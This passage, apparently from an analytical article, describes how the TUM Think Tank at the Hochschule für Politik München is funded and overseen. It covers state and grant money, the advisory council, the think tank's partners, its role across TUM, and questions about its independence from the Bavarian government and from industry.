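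In March 2026 TUM and the think tank, along with seven other German universities, joined the pilot of Catalyst GER, a programme for researchers in the social sciences and humanities who want to put their findings to use (Becker, 2026, *New program for spin-offs from the social sciences*). The programme follows a British model and serves fields where founding a company is less common than in engineering. Researchers first take an online course. Teams can then apply for workshops with a specific project, which may be a start-up, a consulting service, a training course or a public initiative. The most promising team receives an award and closer support.

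TUM has created other bodies with similar aims. TUM (2025) announced that its new Public Science Lab, part of another department, would work closely with the think tank. In June 2026, TUM (2026) announced a Forum for Freedom and Democracy, which will host exhibitions, workshops and civic education in a building on Gabelsbergerstraße that the university will renovate. The forum is meant to bring the expertise of the think tank, the HfP and five other bodies "under one roof". TUM did not say whether the think tank would move there or only contribute to the programme.

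## Who pays for the think tank and who oversees it

The TUM Think Tank is a unit of the HfP and not a legal person, so it depends on other bodies' budgets. The state pays for the HfP, a federal ministry and a foundation pay for particular projects, and TUM contributes its professors' working time. The HfP's advisory council oversees the school's spending, including the think tank's.

### Regular money from the state

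The Bavarian parliament's 2021 bill, whose sponsors described a future think tank at the HfP, listed the cost of the whole reform as "none". Parliament therefore gave the school a new task without promising money for it.

The think tank funded other people's work within months of opening. On 1 June 2022, the Mobilität.Leben researchers thanked it for financial support, and that year it also financed the social media lab's six research groups. Such a new unit is unlikely to have won large grants by then, so the money probably came from funds that the HfP or TUM already had.

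The HfP has little income of its own. Under the Freistaat Bayern act, it may not charge fees for a bachelor's degree or for a master's that follows on from one. *Nichtstaatliche Hochschulen* ("non-state universities"), a section of a Bavarian administrative regulation, lets the HfP apply for state money to replace some of the income it lost when tuition fees ended on 1 October 2013. The regulation groups the school with the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt and colleges run by churches, although parliament founded it. The money is earmarked, so the HfP presumably can't spend it on policy advice.

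Parliament can also give a small institution its own line in the state budget. Bayerischer Landtag's *Haushaltsplan 2026/2027; Einzelplan 15* (2026), the budget committee's recommendation of 25 March on the science ministry's spending, contains many such lines. The committee wanted to give 335,000 euros to the Bukowina-Institut, 140,000 to the Ukrainian Free University and 5,000 to a midwives' congress. Neither the HfP nor the think tank appears among its 26 numbered changes. They may still receive state money, because the committee lists only its changes to the government's draft, which would already include the HfP's regular grant.

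In one of the changes, the committee recommended 30,000 euros for 2026 for "Sailsetters e.V.", a registered association, at the request of the Free Voters and the CSU. SailSetters is the name of a student group that the HfP planned to admit to the Public Policy Impact Program in 2024. If the two are the same, as the name suggests, a group from the program has found supporters in parliament, which is the kind of contact the program is meant to help with. The money would still go to the association, not the think tank.

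None of these documents shows how much of the HfP's regular money the think tank receives.

### The advisory council

The advisory council (*Hochschulbeirat*) adopts the HfP's budget and its staffing plan, the list of posts the school may fill. Under Bavarian law, the council has 20 members. Ten are the elected members of the school's senate: six professors, two students, one representative of the research staff and one of the other staff. Each group in the Landtag sends one member, and a group with more than 50 seats sends a second. TUM's president also has a seat. The council fills the remaining places with people from research, culture, business or professional life, who serve for five years.

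Half the council therefore works or studies at the institution it oversees. The 2021 bill took this split from the general rules for Bavarian universities, whose councils also draw half their members from the senate. Politicians have a large share of the other half. They were entitled to seven places in the summer of 2023, when the Landtag had six groups and only the CSU had more than 50 seats.

The Hochschule für Politik München (HfP) re-formed the council under the new law in October 2022, but the new members did not meet until 13 July 2023. According to the HfP, they received the activity report for 2022, adopted the budget and staffing plan, and discussed the think tank and a planned reform of the bachelor's programme. They also elected the political scientist Ursula Münch and Katrin Suder, a former state secretary in the federal defence ministry, as outside members.

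Gasser chaired the meeting, including the discussion of his own report. By law the rector attends without a vote, so he could not help approve it. The act leaves the details of the council's work to the school's constitution, which may well make the rector its chair.

The HfP describes the budget that the council adopted as the budget for 2022, a year that had ended more than six months earlier. The school may have meant the accounts for 2022, or the date may be a mistake. The previous council had also stayed in office until the end of September 2022 and could have dealt with the budget first. But if the HfP's wording is accurate, the new council approved the plan for the think tank's first year when it was too late to change anything.

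The rector must report to the council on the school's work every year, but the council is not the only check. The administrative director, a post that Dorothea Wörner held in 2023, is also the school's budget officer and in that role does not have to follow the rector's instructions. The council appoints the director on the rector's proposal, with the agreement of TUM's chancellor, who heads the university's administration. The science ministry supervises the HfP, which must invite it to the council's meetings.

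All these rules apply to the school as a whole, and the law provides no separate board for the think tank. Because the school is small, the people who oversee its work sometimes also take part in it. Miranda Schreurs, the professor of environmental and climate policy who chaired the senate in 2023, was one of the researchers on Mobilität.Leben.

### Grants for set projects

For 2023, the Hochschule für Politik München reported 4.2 million euros in research funding for the think tank's labs and programmes, from several successful applications. This is third-party funding, which ministries, foundations or companies give for specific projects over fixed periods.

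The figure counts money won in one year, which the recipients may spend over several, so it is not the think tank's annual budget. If every grant ran for three years, the total would come to 1.4 million euros a year, and some of that would probably go to the professors' own teams or to partners elsewhere. The figure also excludes whatever the HfP and TUM contribute from their regular budgets. The school does not break the figure down by funder or project.

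One known funder from that year is the federal research ministry, which pays for QuantWorld, a learning platform that the Quantum Social Lab and its partners planned to build over three years. The project also includes the scholarships for the Young Quantum Social Scientists, so the lab's training of young researchers depends at least partly on a federal grant.

The other known funder is Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation that had already worked with the think tank in 2022. HfP München's *Professorship of Policy Analysis*, a chapter by Stefan Wurster's team in the activity report for 2024, names the foundation as the funder of the Urban Digitainability Lab and the think tank as a partner, but does not give the amount. The chapter does give the amount for another project, a study of Germany's limit on public borrowing for which the Saarland chamber of employees paid 90,000 euros.

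By the end of 2024, the lab had held an online launch with more than 100 participants. Its staff had also met specialists and city officials about 15 times to look for joint projects, and had agreed on research and advisory partnerships with several German cities.

A job advertisement from spring 2025 gives a better idea of what the foundation is paying for. HfP München was looking for someone to develop an "academy", a training programme in which city employees learn to combine digital and environmental planning, write practical guides for city administrations, and work with the other members of the academy's consortium. Siewert and Wurster lead the lab together.

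The full-time post ended on 31 March 2027, less than two years after the deadline for applications. One of its duties was to plan how the programme could continue permanently, so the lab had to start looking for its next source of money while it was still hiring.

QuantWorld's three-year grant, counted from 2023, ends at about the same time, so both of the think tank's known project grants are close to ending unless the funders have extended them. A think tank that relies on project grants may lose experienced staff each time a project finishes.

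### Rooms, working time and partners

The think tank receives much of its support in kind. Its rooms are in the HfP's building near Königsplatz, where in 2023 it also hosted events for partners inside and outside the university. TUM pays the professors who join the labs, at no cost to the think tank. The researchers it worked with that year came from the HfP and at least five of TUM's schools. The think tank would probably need a much larger budget if it had to pay for their time.

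The HfP lists some of the think tank's partners for 2023: the Bavarian ministries of justice, of digital affairs, and of housing, building and transport, the German Foreign Office, the City of Munich and the consulting firm PwC. It says separately that the Quantum Social Lab was working with the companies Terra Quantum, Quantinuum and Strangeworks to set up joint projects.

The think tank's partners are involved in different ways. The justice ministry ran three events with it, and the transport ministry had a representative on the commission that supported Mobilität.Leben. Either ministry may also have paid for something, but the list of partners does not distinguish funders from hosts, advisers or guests. The science minister met the think tank's leaders in February 2024, but the meeting is not evidence of a grant.

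### A growing role across TUM

Although the think tank belongs to the Hochschule für Politik München (HfP), TUM increasingly uses it for the whole university. In 2023 it worked with TUM's communications department and its institute for lifelong learning on a strategy for how researchers in every subject should engage with the public. The HfP announced that the three would continue this work in 2024 and also train people in the necessary skills.

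TUM has since involved the think tank in other ventures. In October 2025 it named the think tank a close partner of the new Public Science Lab. In March 2026 the think tank and the lab joined the pilot of Catalyst GER, a programme for social scientists who want to apply their findings. The Forum for Freedom and Democracy, announced in June 2026, is larger, but the think tank is only one of its seven contributors.

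The law makes this kind of exchange easy. It requires TUM to support the HfP and makes cooperation with TUM's research institutions one of the HfP's tasks. The school's constitution may also allow the rector to assign HfP research assistants to work at TUM. Since 2021 the HfP's administrative director has also been able to run the administration of the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology, and the rector can serve as its dean.

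Oversight of the think tank is split between the HfP and TUM. The HfP's advisory council can examine what the school spends on the think tank, but it does not adopt TUM's budget. If TUM pays for work on the university's engagement strategy or the forum, its own governing bodies have to check the spending. The main link between the two is TUM's president, who sits on the council and proposes the rector.

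### The question of independence

The think tank advises ministries of the state that funds its host, the HfP. The state's science ministry supervises the HfP, and the minister formally appoints its rector. In February 2024 the minister was Markus Blume, the first-named sponsor of the 2021 bill that anticipated the think tank. None of this is improper, but a unit with such close ties to a government may hesitate to embarrass it.

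The minister can't appoint a rector alone, however. Under the Freistaat Bayern act, TUM's president proposes a candidate and the advisory council votes by secret ballot. The term is normally six years, longer than the five between Bavarian elections. The ministry that supervises the school is not among those the HfP lists as the think tank's partners, although they all belong to the same government.

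Professors at the school have stronger protection than employees on project contracts, whose posts depend on the next grant. The professors hold their posts at TUM, so they should not lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding. Germany's constitution also guarantees the freedom of research and teaching, and the HfP's own law makes independent research one of its tasks.

Publication is another safeguard. The Mobilität.Leben team, whose project involved the state's transport ministry, published its results even though they showed that the popular 9-euro ticket had taken few cars off the road. But the ticket was a federal policy, so criticism of it did little harm to the Bavarian government. A critical report on one of Bavaria's own programmes would be a better test. Outsiders also can't judge advice that the think tank's members give in closed workshops or training sessions.

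The HfP lists TikTok, Google and YouTube as members of the social media lab's network and does not describe them as funders, but they could still influence the lab's work. Platform staff took part in the workshops at which Christian Djeffal's team revised REMODE, a method for assessing the risks of the companies' own services. Their knowledge of the services makes their advice useful, but they also have an interest in a method that requires little of their companies. Regulators, users and civil society groups took part too, which makes it harder for one side to shape the result unnoticed.

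Fuller disclosure would settle some of these doubts. The HfP's chapter on the think tank for 2023 reports 4.2 million euros in grants but doesn't break the total down by funder, so readers can't tell whether any of it came from a company. The school names who funded QuantWorld and the Urban Digitainability Lab, but not the amounts.

The chapter also doesn't mention an outside evaluation of the think tank. The Urban Digitainability Lab has a project to measure its impact, also funded by Mercator, but HfP München lists this project under the professorship of Wurster, who helps to lead the lab. Similarly, HfP München advertised for one person to both develop and evaluate the training programme's courses.
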